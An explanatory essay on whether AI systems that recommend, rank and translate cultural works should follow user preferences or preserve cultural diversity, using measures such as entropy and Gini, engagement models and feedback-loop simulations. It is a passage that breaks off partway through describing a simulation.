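# Should AI that selects, translates and recommends cultural works aim to preserve cultural diversity?

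## The systems, the two possible aims and the meaning of cultural diversity

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will choose or like and uses those predictions to order what the user sees. Music and film streaming services depend on these systems, online bookshops use them too, and many people now also ask chatbots what to read or watch. Suppose a music service has ten slots to fill on the home page of a listener in Finland. Quite possibly nobody at the company decides how many of the ten songs should be Finnish. The engineers give the system an aim, such as keeping people listening for as long as possible, and the number of Finnish songs is a by-product. If the aim were instead to keep music from many cultures in view, the same listener would get a different page.

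There are too many works for anyone to browse, so a person or a system has to select. Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, a report for the European Commission, put the number of tracks on streaming services in 2023 at 184 million, of which nearly 80 million drew fewer than ten streams. In their survey of a little over 400 Europeans, 89% found new music through streaming platforms and 85% through friends and family. They also found that domestic artists had 24% of the songs in European countries' top streaming charts, and artists from other EU countries had 14%. If the Finnish listener's ten songs matched that average, two or three would be Finnish, one or two would come from elsewhere in the EU, and about six from the rest of the world.

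In this report, "curatorial AI" means any AI system that selects, ranks, presents or translates cultural works. Recommenders and the language models that people ask for suggestions are both examples, but they work differently.

### How the systems choose

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for developers, describes a common design with three steps. The first, candidate generation, is a fast, rough search that narrows the catalogue, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. In the second, scoring, a slower and more precise model gives each candidate a number and selects the ten or so with the highest. The third, re-ranking, adjusts the list for things the score leaves out. At this step the system drops items the user has disliked and moves newer ones up, and engineers can add a rule about diversity.

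Real systems are more complicated. In *Gryphon*, Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) at the Russian technology company Yandex describe a large music service in which more than 15 separate candidate generators together proposed 10,000 tracks for each request. A quick filter cut these to 3,000, and a final model ranked them. The service measured success mainly by total listening time.

If the candidate generators select only two Finnish songs for the Finnish listener, no later rule can put five on the page. More generally, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) argue in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that most services diversify at the re-ranking step, which helps little when the candidate pool lacks variety.

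Some services are now combining the steps. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by the Sona Team at Yandex Music, describes a single model that both finds and ranks tracks. The team tested it on smart speakers, on a stream that starts playing before the listener has named any artist, genre or mood, so the system makes nearly all of the choice. The new model raised the number of active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42% compared with the older chain of models.

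For each past listening event, this model takes in the track, the artist, the track's length, two facts about where the listening happened, whether the user pressed "like", and how much of the track played. None of these fields is a country or a language. Origin can still influence the model indirectly, because a separate component turns every track into a short code based on its audio, title, artists, tags and the listening patterns around it, and Finnish songs that the same people play may well end up with similar codes. But the team's training objectives do not include the share of Finnish music. The older production system has one diversity rule, which bars two tracks by the same artist from a single batch, so a batch of songs by ten different American singers would satisfy it.

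A language model does not go through these steps. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives, and a user asks it for a film or a book in ordinary words. The simplest request in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) consists of a list of what a user likes and a call for 50 recommendations. Used this way, the model has no licensed catalogue to search and no log of what other users played. The titles it recommends depend heavily on which works people have written about, and how much. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark study, found that language models also have popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to show popular items more often than users' tastes would justify.

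The two kinds of system are already becoming less distinct. According to *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026), YouTube Music uses a language model to build a profile that sorts a user's listening into groups, suggests artists for each group whom the user probably hasn't come across, and gives a reason for each suggestion. When no profile is ready, YouTube Music uses its ordinary recommender.

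### The preference target and the pluralism target

In AI research, alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values or purposes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides this task into a normative part, choosing a value, and a technical part, making a system reliably act on it. Getting a recommender to fill 40% of its slots with Finnish songs would be a fairly easy technical task, but whether anyone should do it is a normative question. Gabriel argues that data on people's behaviour can't settle normative questions, because what people do and believe may be mistaken.

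Gabriel also shows that "aligned" could mean many things, even for one person and one machine. A system might follow the person's instructions, the intentions behind them, or the preferences that the person's choices reveal. It might instead follow the preferences the person would have under better conditions, the person's interests, or moral values. In culture, the debate has mostly been between two aims.

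The preference target is the aim of giving each user what that user wants, which services usually infer from behaviour. There are good reasons for this aim. The listener in Finland is an adult who pays for a service and has no duty to support Finnish music. Nobody else is obviously better placed to judge what that person should hear, and a company that overrules its users' tastes replaces them with its own. The preference target also doesn't have to work against local culture. Clarke and colleagues found signs that recommenders can detect a taste for national music in users who already listen to it, so someone who plays mostly Finnish metal should be recommended mostly Finnish metal.

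Under the pluralism target, a system has to keep works from many cultures, languages and traditions visible across a population, alongside or above individual preference. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives one of the clearer statements of this aim, starting from public service media, meaning broadcasters and similar bodies that answer to the public and are often publicly funded. Personalisation tries to maximise each individual's satisfaction, but these bodies also serve what the paper calls cultural citizenship, which requires spreading a plurality of works so that people encounter both the variety within their own culture and other people's cultures. An earlier paper from the same project, *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (2022), also emphasises shared experience. On this view, it is not enough for every work to find some small audience if hardly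 anyone encounters the same works as their neighbours.

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests the system should consider. One listener's recommendations make almost no difference to Finnish music, but a million listeners' recommendations may determine whether Finnish musicians can find an audience at all. A system that scores each song against each user's taste doesn't account for this combined effect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same issue for AI in general, namely whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences and well-being. A defender of the preference target can reply that other people's interest in a healthy Finnish music scene is a reason for grants and music schools, but a poor reason to change someone's playlist.

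The pluralism target also involves a trade-off. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, observes that diversity rarely comes without one, since deliberate diversification means promoting options that would otherwise rank lower. When filling the ten slots, a pluralist system must therefore at some point show a song that it predicts this listener will like less than another one, or else it is pursuing the preference target.

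Much of what technology companies call diversity is of this second sort. Bengani and colleagues collected the reasons platforms give for diversifying. Instagram wants to avoid showing several posts in a row from one person, TikTok wants to catch interests that users haven't yet expressed, and variety tends to keep people subscribed. The Yandex team likewise writes that familiar tracks reliably hold listeners in the short term, while the benefit of new favourites comes over a longer period. These are sensible commercial goals, but only some of them relate to culture. Spotify's stated wish to spread listening across more artists is the closest to a cultural aim.

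A middle position is that a system should serve what users would want on reflection. Clicks are weak evidence of this because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out, the preferences people reveal may be vague, misinformed or harmful, and may also be adaptive, meaning shaped by what was on offer. A listener who has only come across American pop on a service might love Finnish folk music but have no way of finding out. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes a similar view in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. It wants AI to help people "reflect in ways they would endorse" and see more truly by their own standards. The passage is about reasoning and ethics, so applying it to music takes an extra step, though a fairly easy one.

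This position brings the two targets closer together, but they still differ because it considers each person separately. Some Finns would think hard about their listening and conclude that they want ten American songs, and a system that respects their considered preferences would then have to play them. The system would therefore support cultural diversity only to the extent that people want it after reflection.

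### What "cultural diversity" refers to

The usual legal starting point is UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005), a treaty that defines cultural diversity in Article 4 as "the manifold ways in which the cultures of groups and societies find expression". The article adds that people pass these expressions on within and among groups, and that diversity also lies in the different ways of creating, distributing and enjoying works, whatever technology they involve. A recommender distributes works, so its effects fall within this definition.

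The treaty places obligations on states, not directly on streaming companies. Its principles give some support to both sides. Article 2 makes individuals' ability to choose cultural expressions a condition of protecting diversity, and it also calls for equitable access to a wide range of works from all over the world. The definition includes no measure of diversity, so nobody could use it to work out whether Finland has more cultural diversity this year than last.

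People who speak of cultural diversity often differ over whether they mean variety in the works available, the works shown or the works consumed. A catalogue may hold a hundred thousand Finnish songs while the home page shows none of them. Exposure diversity is the variety of works that people are shown. It depends on discoverability, the likelihood that an audience notices a work online and takes it up. Exposure does not guarantee that anyone listens, since a user can skip every unfamiliar song on the page. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, while collective diversity is how evenly a whole population's consumption is spread over works, artists or origins.

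Researchers have not always kept these apart. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and found the terminology highly fragmented. They sort findings on diversity by whether they concern individual users, single items (such as how varied a song's audience is) or the system as a whole. Listeners' impressions are not much of a guide either, because a song can be new to someone and still come from the same place as everything else they play. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 62% of users felt that algorithms helped them discover new music, but far fewer reported hearing more national, European or non-English work.

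Cultural diversity can mean variety within a country or difference between countries. If every Finn heard only Finnish music and every Swede only Swedish music, the two countries would differ as much as possible, but neither would have any variety of origin. If both listened to the same mixture from fifty nations, each would have plenty of variety, but they would not differ from each other. Article 7 of the treaty says states should encourage access to people's own cultural expressions and to diverse expressions from their territory and abroad, so it supports some of each. A quota for domestic songs and a programme to help songs cross borders can therefore both count as promoting cultural diversity, even though the first would fill more of the ten slots with domestic songs and the second would fill more with foreign ones.

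Stirling warns that diversity is a property of a whole system, never of one of its elements, yet people in policy debates regularly speak of an option they favour as if it were diverse in itself, sometimes because they favour it for other reasons. For example, adding a Finnish song to a page of nine American songs makes the page more varied by origin, while adding it to a page of five American and four Finnish songs only evens out the numbers. If the other nine songs on the page are all Finnish, replacing it with almost anything foreign would make the page more varied. There may still be excellent reasons to support Finnish music, such as keeping a small language in use, but they should be presented as separate from diversity.

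### Measuring it

Stirling breaks diversity down into variety, balance and disparity. Variety is how many types of thing there are, balance is how much there is of each type, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. If any of these rises while the others stay the same, diversity rises. *An Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market* applies these properties separately to the films that companies supply, those that distributors carry and those that audiences watch, which keeps the catalogue apart from consumption, as described above.

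Two formulas do most of the work in research on recommenders. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly plays are spread over items. For n items with play counts w₁ to wₙ and an average count of w̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄)

The Gini coefficient is the sum of the differences in plays between every pair of items, scaled by the average. It is 0 when all items get equal plays and close to 1 when one item out of very many gets them all, so a high Gini means low diversity. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, stresses that it measures balance but not variety.

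Shannon entropy comes from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of plays that go to item i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions one would need, on average, to find out which item a randomly picked play belonged to. With a single item there is nothing to ask and the entropy is 0. With four equally popular items it takes two questions. Entropy rises both with the number of items and with the evenness of the shares, so it mixes variety and balance in one figure.

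Whether entropy rises or falls can depend on whose plays are counted. Suppose four listeners each play ten tracks. At first, each plays only their own favourite artist, and no two share a favourite, so every individual's entropy is 0 bits. Across all forty plays, each of the four artists has a quarter, so the collective entropy is 2 bits. The listeners then start using a recommender, and all four come to split their plays evenly between the same two of these artists. Each person's entropy rises to 1 bit, but the collective entropy falls to 1 bit because the other two artists have lost their whole audience.

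| | Each listener plays only their own artist | All four split their plays between the same two artists |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one listener's plays | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of all plays together | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Gini of one listener's plays, over artists that listener played | 0 | 0 |
| Gini of all plays together, over all four artists | 0 | 0.5 |

Every listener in this example now listens to a wider range of music, but the population as a whole listens to a narrower range, and half the artists may need to find other work.

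When everyone plays the same number of tracks, collective entropy equals average individual entropy plus a term for how much the listeners differ from one another. At the start, in bits, that is 2 = 0 + 2, and afterwards it is 1 = 1 + 0. Individual listening became more varied by one bit, but the differences between listeners fell from two bits to zero. Researchers call a fall in such differences homogenisation. If the four listeners were four countries, the sums would be the same, and variety within each country would rise while the countries became alike.

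Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) build this separation into their definitions in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. They measure how far users' average tastes lie from one another and, separately, how widely each user's tastes range. They define the filter bubble effect as the first measure divided by the second. The recommender in the example eliminates every filter bubble, which should please someone worried mainly about bubbles but alarm someone worried about homogenisation.

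The diversity of individuals' consumption can also fall while diversity across all users rises. Bengani and colleagues cite an experiment at Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations cut the diversity of individuals' listening by 11.5% and raised the diversity of all listening together by almost 6%. Individual users listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but their listening differed more from one another's. Reporting that a recommender "increased diversity" is therefore not very informative without specifying whether this means diversity for individuals or across all users.

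The third row of the table can mislead, because one listener's Gini is 0 in both situations even though that listener went from one artist to two. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, compute individual diversity this way, counting only the items that the person has consumed. A listener who plays a single artist for a whole year would therefore score 0, the value for perfectly even listening. Their collective figure covers every item in the data, which is why the collective Gini in the example rises to 0.5. If the sum had covered only the two artists who still had listeners, the collective Gini would have stayed at 0 and would not have shown the damage.

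Neither formula accounts for disparity. The entropy and the Gini are the same whether the two surviving artists are both rappers from Helsinki or one is a rapper from Helsinki and the other sings joik, the traditional song of the Sámi, the indigenous people of the far north. Stirling gives an ecological example, in which a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. For music, someone has to judge how far apart two traditions are, and there is no neutral way to measure this.

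The same judgement also affects the earlier, less visible choice of what to count. If all four artists in the example are Finnish, a count by country gives a collective entropy of 0 both before and after, so that measure shows no loss. Counting by language, genre or record label size may give a different answer each time. Any statistic about cultural diversity depends on someone's view of which differences matter, and in published studies that view often depends on which categories the data happened to include.

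The ten slots raise three questions. The first is how AI systems affect diversity, which is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for the catalogue, the page, the person and the population. The second is whether diversity is worth preserving when that means showing some people songs they will probably like less, which is a moral question and cannot be answered by measurement. The third is who should choose the categories and decide how much satisfaction to give up for them if diversity is worth preserving. It is far from clear whether that should be the company, the government or the listener in Finland.

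## What it means to give users what they prefer

A music service finds out what a listener in Finland likes mostly by recording what they do. It logs which songs they play, which they skip and how soon, and which they "like". Film services also log watch time and ratings. A model uses these records to score each work. If it estimates a 70% chance that the listener will play a pop song to the end and a 40% chance for a Finnish folk song, the service puts the pop song on the home page, even if the folk song would later have become a favourite.

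According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platforms treat engagement, such as clicks and plays, as a way of keeping users, and would choose retention if the two conflicted. The essay adds that the items with the highest predicted engagement are often poor, such as clickbait and scams, because engagement measures only immediate appeal. Retention is probably a better sign of satisfaction, but it takes longer to measure, and a renewed subscription doesn't show which songs the subscriber was glad to hear.

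Researchers who aim at something other than engagement often end up measuring it anyway. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Tuzhilin (2026) developed a measure of the curiosity that a recommendation evokes, which matched survey respondents' reports of their own curiosity. Tuzhilin then tested a recommender built on this measure at a large Asian video platform, and reports the benefits as more clicks, views and time spent. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, also measures value as additional engagement. It notes that higher retention should mean consumers are better off, but its model covers only what people choose.

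### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what the person would want after thinking it over with enough information and experience.

Suppose the listener skips three Finnish folk songs in a week but says in a survey that they would like to hear more folk music. Their revealed preference conflicts with their stated one. After a month of proper listening, they might find that they love folk music, or that they only liked the idea of loving it. Stated preferences are therefore not always closer than revealed ones to a person's considered wishes.

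Salvador (2026) reports in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that on Netflix, recent viewing gradually outweighs the preferences members give when they create a profile. This is sensible if their tastes have changed. But someone who joined to watch Finnish cinema and then spent a tired winter watching American sitcoms will probably be recommended more sitcoms.

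### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company could fail its users in this way even if it cared only about their happiness. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from how much the guest has eaten, and refilling the bowl could make things worse.

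Their model divides the user into two selves. An impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A forward-looking self decides whether to open the service and when it has had enough, but it can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual ones. The model has four quantities:

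- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The forward-looking self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. For a user who opens the service, this gives

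expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table shows an example with v = 3 and W = 1.

| | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 items | 10 |
| The company makes the content more moreish (p = 0.9) | 14 items | 1 |
| The company makes the content interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 items | 28 |

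A company that looks only at session length sees the same improvement in both cases, although one change nearly eliminates the benefit to the user and the other almost triples it. If p rises a little more, to about 0.91, sessions reach their maximum of 15 items and the benefit falls to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

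Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with items of lower value. They also show that maximising engagement works well if nothing is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

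It is unclear whether music is more like chips or salad. The harm from overlong sessions depends on W, which is close to zero for someone who plays music while cooking. Lower value seems a more likely problem than overlong sessions. Pleasant, forgettable songs that nobody bothers to turn off could produce more listening time than a few songs that the listener would remember for years.

The paper suggests asking users after a session how happy they are with how they spent their time. If changes that lengthen sessions also improve the answers, the company can rely more on its engagement data. Surveys yield far less data than logs, so they are more useful for checking the engagement data than for replacing it.

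### Whether preferences are the right aim

The chips model assumes that users have actual preferences, which their behaviour reveals badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should have such a basic role at all. They criticise four ideas that they think dominate AI alignment:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible.
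- Rational agents maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

In many papers on recommender systems, researchers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding.

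Part of their criticism concerns inference. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, according to the formula

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. If the listener picks an American song over a Finnish one 73% of the time, the formula implies that β times the difference in expected utility is about 1. The listener may like the American song slightly more and choose consistently, or like it much more and choose inconsistently, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which random noise doesn't capture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that it is hard to rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people choose what they like least.

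They also argue that some values have no common scale. A listener may care about a dance track because it is fun and about a lullaby because their grandmother sang it. A recommender has to score both songs, but the listener may never have compared them and may form a preference only when forced to choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. The standards for a music recommender would then depend on whether it is more like a shop assistant, a radio presenter or a librarian. We expect a shop assistant to find what we ask for, but we might expect a librarian to keep a broad collection on display. The argument doesn't establish the pluralism target, since the negotiators could decide that a recommender's job is to play what each user likes.

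Their own view also allows a reply. They accept that a score learned from people's choices can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. Choosing the next song for someone's run is plausibly such a task. Choosing most of the music someone hears over twenty years is much less narrow, but a service may end up doing that by choosing the next song thousands of times.

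### Tastes that change with exposure

Over twenty years, the listener's tastes will also change, partly because of what the service plays. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, published a model of this process in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. An older idea in economics is that exposure to a kind of art keeps increasing a person's enjoyment of it. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, assumes instead that enjoyment rises with exposure, reaches a peak and then falls as the style becomes stale. A simple way to write the idea, which is not Knight's own equation, is

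engagement = quality + h(familiarity)

where h first rises and then falls. The service observes engagement but not its two parts. If a song does badly, it may be a bad song, or the listener may not have heard enough music of that kind.

Knight describes two ways a service can go wrong. One is to judge too early. The invented figures below show a listener's enjoyment, out of 10, of two styles if the service plays one of them regularly for five quarters.

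| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| New style | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Familiar style, total so far | 6 | 12 | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| New style, total so far | 2 | 6 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The new style is better for this listener in the long run, but its total doesn't overtake the other's until the fourth quarter. Knight notes that platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, while people's tastes develop over years. A service could account for familiarity perfectly and still drop the new style because it maximises engagement over the next three months.

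The other mistake is to treat the effect of familiarity as fixed taste. Suppose a service takes the first score of 2 as a measure of the new style's quality. It stops playing the style, so the listener never gets used to it, and the next test gives another 2. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the service's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving as it does. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this kind of service eventually stops exploring. The service can also make listeners tire of a good item by showing it too often, while showing a poor one just enough to confirm that it is poor. It never discovers that listeners would enjoy the good item again after a break.

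Knight finds that a less accurate recommender can make listeners better off. Moderate errors introduce some unfamiliar music and give listeners a break from overplayed music, but too much error makes the recommendations useless. Dolan reports that Knight checked the mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials each, and that the benefit was clearer with three or more items to choose from. A company could get this benefit without making its system worse. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, models that account for the effect of past recommendations on familiarity, and deliberate exploration.

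These results come from a model. Knight didn't study actual listeners, and as Salvador points out, the paper doesn't show that Spotify or Netflix is making its service stale. There is some evidence for the central assumption. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review of research on musical preference in which 50 of 57 studies fitted all or part of a curve where liking rises and then falls. This support is weaker than it looks, because a study in which liking only rose, or only fell, would also count. Listeners also may not always need repeated exposure to value music. *Unknown pleasures* (2023), which studied people's responses to recommendations of unfamiliar Australian art music, argues that familiarity is an inadequate explanation and describes functional, emotional and intellectual ways in which listeners valued the music.

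Companies have also begun to consider what users will want over longer periods, not just what they will click on. Salvador reports that a new Spotify system for podcasts increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in online tests, and that Spotify has tried to predict whether listeners will stay with a new podcast for two months. That is still a short time compared with the two decades hip-hop took to become the top-selling genre in America, according to Knight.

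If Knight is right, playing unfamiliar music would make listeners happier in the long run, which gives services a reason to do it regardless of the pluralism target. How much this would help cultural diversity is unclear, since unfamiliar music may come from the listener's own culture.

### Can satisfied users vindicate a recommender?

A company might answer its critics by pointing out that its users like what they get. The trouble is that the recommendations may have helped to produce this liking. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) gives a simple equation for the effect of exposure:

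π(t+1) − π(t) = γ(v(t) − π(t))

Here π is the user's taste, v is the content the system recommends (a different v from the one in the chips model), and γ is the fraction of the gap between π and v that closes at each step. Unlike in Knight's model, users here do not get bored.

Suppose taste runs from 0 (American pop) to 1 (Finnish folk), and two listeners both start at 0.5. One service plays only pop, the other plays only folk, and γ is 0.1 a month. After a year the first listener is at about 0.14 and the second at about 0.86. Each now much prefers their own service's music, and each company could confirm this with a survey. But the surveys would not show which service was better for its listener, since each listener would have been about as satisfied with the other service if they had started there.

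A taste that a recommender helped form is still real. Everyone's tastes come from somewhere, and someone who loves jazz because a parent played it at home really does love jazz. But satisfying a taste the recommender helped form is poor evidence that it chose well. Better evidence would come from people who know both the music it recommends and the alternatives, or from an experiment that randomly assigns listeners different recommendations for several years and then lets them switch.

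Radio stations, record shops and critics shaped people's tastes too, and they did not simply pass on their own enthusiasms. Kaparoglu (2018) notes in *Matchmakers or tastemakers?* that selecting works for particular audiences, measuring those audiences' behaviour and guiding them with recommendations are all long-standing practices. The older gatekeepers were not always open-minded, either. By Knight's own account, black radio in America was reluctant to play hip-hop for years after its first commercial hit in 1979.

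Friends may be no better than algorithms at leading users to unfamiliar material. In the *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) experiment, users generally preferred articles that were less diverse and repeated what they had already seen, but algorithmic selection was associated with more engagement with novel articles than social cues were.

The reply is therefore a good objection to the view that people's tastes were free of outside influence before recommenders. But it doesn't vindicate recommenders, because if radio formed its listeners' tastes, their satisfaction was also poor evidence that radio served them well. The number of separate influences on a person matters more. Radio stations showed little interest in hip-hop, but it survived because people could hear it elsewhere, first at parties in the Bronx. Knight's warning about hip-hop is based on an imagined algorithm that controls all music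 discovery, whereas in the European survey described earlier, nearly as many people found music through friends and family as through streaming. The more of a person's listening one system chooses, the weaker the person's enjoyment is as evidence that the system chooses well.

### The case for the preference target

Even if behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, somebody else's opinion may be worse evidence. Unlike a cultural official, the listener knows whether a song is for a funeral, a workout or a crying baby. People also find works by browsing and searching, as *Contingent Discoverability* (2026) points out. The paper, based on a survey of 1,501 people, disputes the assumption that algorithms largely override users' autonomy on streaming services.

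Complaints about other people's taste also have a bad history. The notes to *What are recommendation algorithms doing to our sense of taste?*, an episode of the podcast The Minefield, observe that taste often has a class dimension, since liking the right things signals that a person belongs to the group that has learned to appreciate them. A critic who says that users would prefer art music "on reflection" may be describing the tastes of the critic's own social circle. According to *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content*, studies that find distortions in what recommenders promote give no guidance on what good curation would be.

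Two papers suggest that personalisation helps people, too. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment in which a better recommender increased overall engagement. The paper attributes this to the system replacing poorly matched hits with less popular titles that suited the viewer better. Lee and Johar ran eleven experiments for *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement* (2026) and found that content which seemed tailored to people's tastes increased enjoyment among those with a weak attachment to a field such as music. It also made them more willing to discuss the field, although it had the opposite effect on enthusiasts.

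One philosophical objection to giving users what they prefer is that enjoyment isn't everything. Cross argues in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* that relying too much on recommendations can weaken people's aesthetic autonomy and make them explore less. But Cross also thinks it can reduce the satisfaction they take in art. Defenders of giving users what they prefer can accept the lost satisfaction as a reason to build a better recommender, but they object to letting someone else decide what that satisfaction should consist of, which looks like paternalism.

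This defence is most convincing when users can correct the system themselves. If the listener in Finland wants more Finnish music, a setting could provide it, and neither the company nor the state would need to decide how much Finnish music is good for people. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) include control among the values that recommenders should serve. Users have control when they can choose what they see and how much the service personalises it, and can understand how the selection works. Playlists and topic selection are existing examples.

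In practice, controls do less than this. Stray and colleagues cite one study in which controls that did nothing could still make users more satisfied, and another in which users could fail to notice even large effects of controls that worked, so satisfaction with a control doesn't prove that it works. They also say that how to make controls people will actually use is an open problem in the field. The preferences that Netflix members give at sign-up are a kind of control, but they lose influence unless the members' viewing matches them. Where users have a legal right to switch off profiling, they can stop the service from inferring their tastes, but this doesn't tell it what they would rather hear.

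Controls also depend on what users already know. A listener can reject a song by pressing "dislike", but can't ask for a tradition they have never heard of. A setting for more unfamiliar music would partly solve this. It would resemble the deliberate exploration Knight recommends, with the listener choosing how much. But someone who tried it for a week might well hear a lot of music they didn't yet like and turn the setting off.

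## How recommendation changes the range of what people consume

A recommender learns from what people play, and what people play depends partly on what it recommends, which researchers call a feedback loop. There is some evidence that this loop can narrow the listener in Finland to fewer and fewer kinds of music, some that it can push everyone in Finland towards the same songs, and some that it can help people find music they would otherwise never have heard.

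### A model with marbles

An Instagram engineering post (2020) illustrates the loop with an urn. The urn starts with one red marble, for action films, and one grey marble, for comedies, to represent a viewer who likes both equally. The viewer draws a marble at random, watches a film of that genre, and puts the marble back with another of the same colour. Watching an action film therefore makes the next film more likely to be an action film.

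After two draws, the viewer has watched two action films with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, two comedies with the same probability, and one of each with the remaining 1/3. Likewise, after 100 draws every number of action films from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The share of action films eventually settles, because one more marble hardly matters once the urn holds thousands, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 20% chance that one genre gets more than nine tenths of the viewing, and a 50% chance that each genre keeps at least a quarter.

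Instagram concludes that one genre always comes to dominate heavily. That is a mistake, and it conflicts with the post's own correct remark that after 100 draws an urn with 85 red marbles is as likely as an urn with one. The model does show that the split is arbitrary. A viewer who ends up watching 80% action films started with no preference, and the first few draws largely determined the outcome.

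In a second version, the viewer adds a marble of the colour opposite to the one drawn. If the urn is 80% red, four draws in five add a grey marble, so the share moves back towards half and stays close to it. Instagram notes that a service built like this would keep tastes broad but wouldn't engage anyone much in the short run, because it shows people less of what they have just chosen.

To extend the urn model from one person to a population, suppose a million viewers each have their own urn and add marbles of whatever colour they draw. In the long run the average viewer's entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits. Viewing as a whole stays half and half, because as many viewers drift towards action as towards comedy. Suppose instead that the service keeps a single urn that all the viewers draw from and add to. Each viewer's entropy falls by the same amount on average, but everyone drifts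 in the same direction.

| Same-colour rule, long-run averages | Entropy of one viewer's films | Entropy of all viewing together |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each viewer has a separate urn | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| All viewers share one urn | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

A recommender that used only a person's own history would narrow what each viewer watches and make viewers more different from one another. One that used only everyone's combined history would also narrow what they watch, but would make them more alike. Real recommenders use both kinds of history, so they fall somewhere in between.

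### A simulated feedback loop

Barlacchi and colleagues built a much more detailed loop in February 2026. They started from two sets of real records. One covers purchases on Amazon by 1,021 Americans, across 1,448 items that seem to be types of product, such as coffee. The other covers 366 users of the music site Last.fm between 2006 and 2008, across 9,254 artists. The first six months of records set up the model, which then simulates two years, day by day:

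1. Each active user picks as many items as the same user really picked on that day.
2. For each pick, the user follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate. The recommender lists the 20 items with the highest scores for this user, who picks one of them at random, with better-scoring items more likely.
3. Otherwise the user chooses alone, from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites from the past and 20% random items that are new to the user.
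4. At the end of each month, the recommender trains again on the accumulated data, including the simulated choices.

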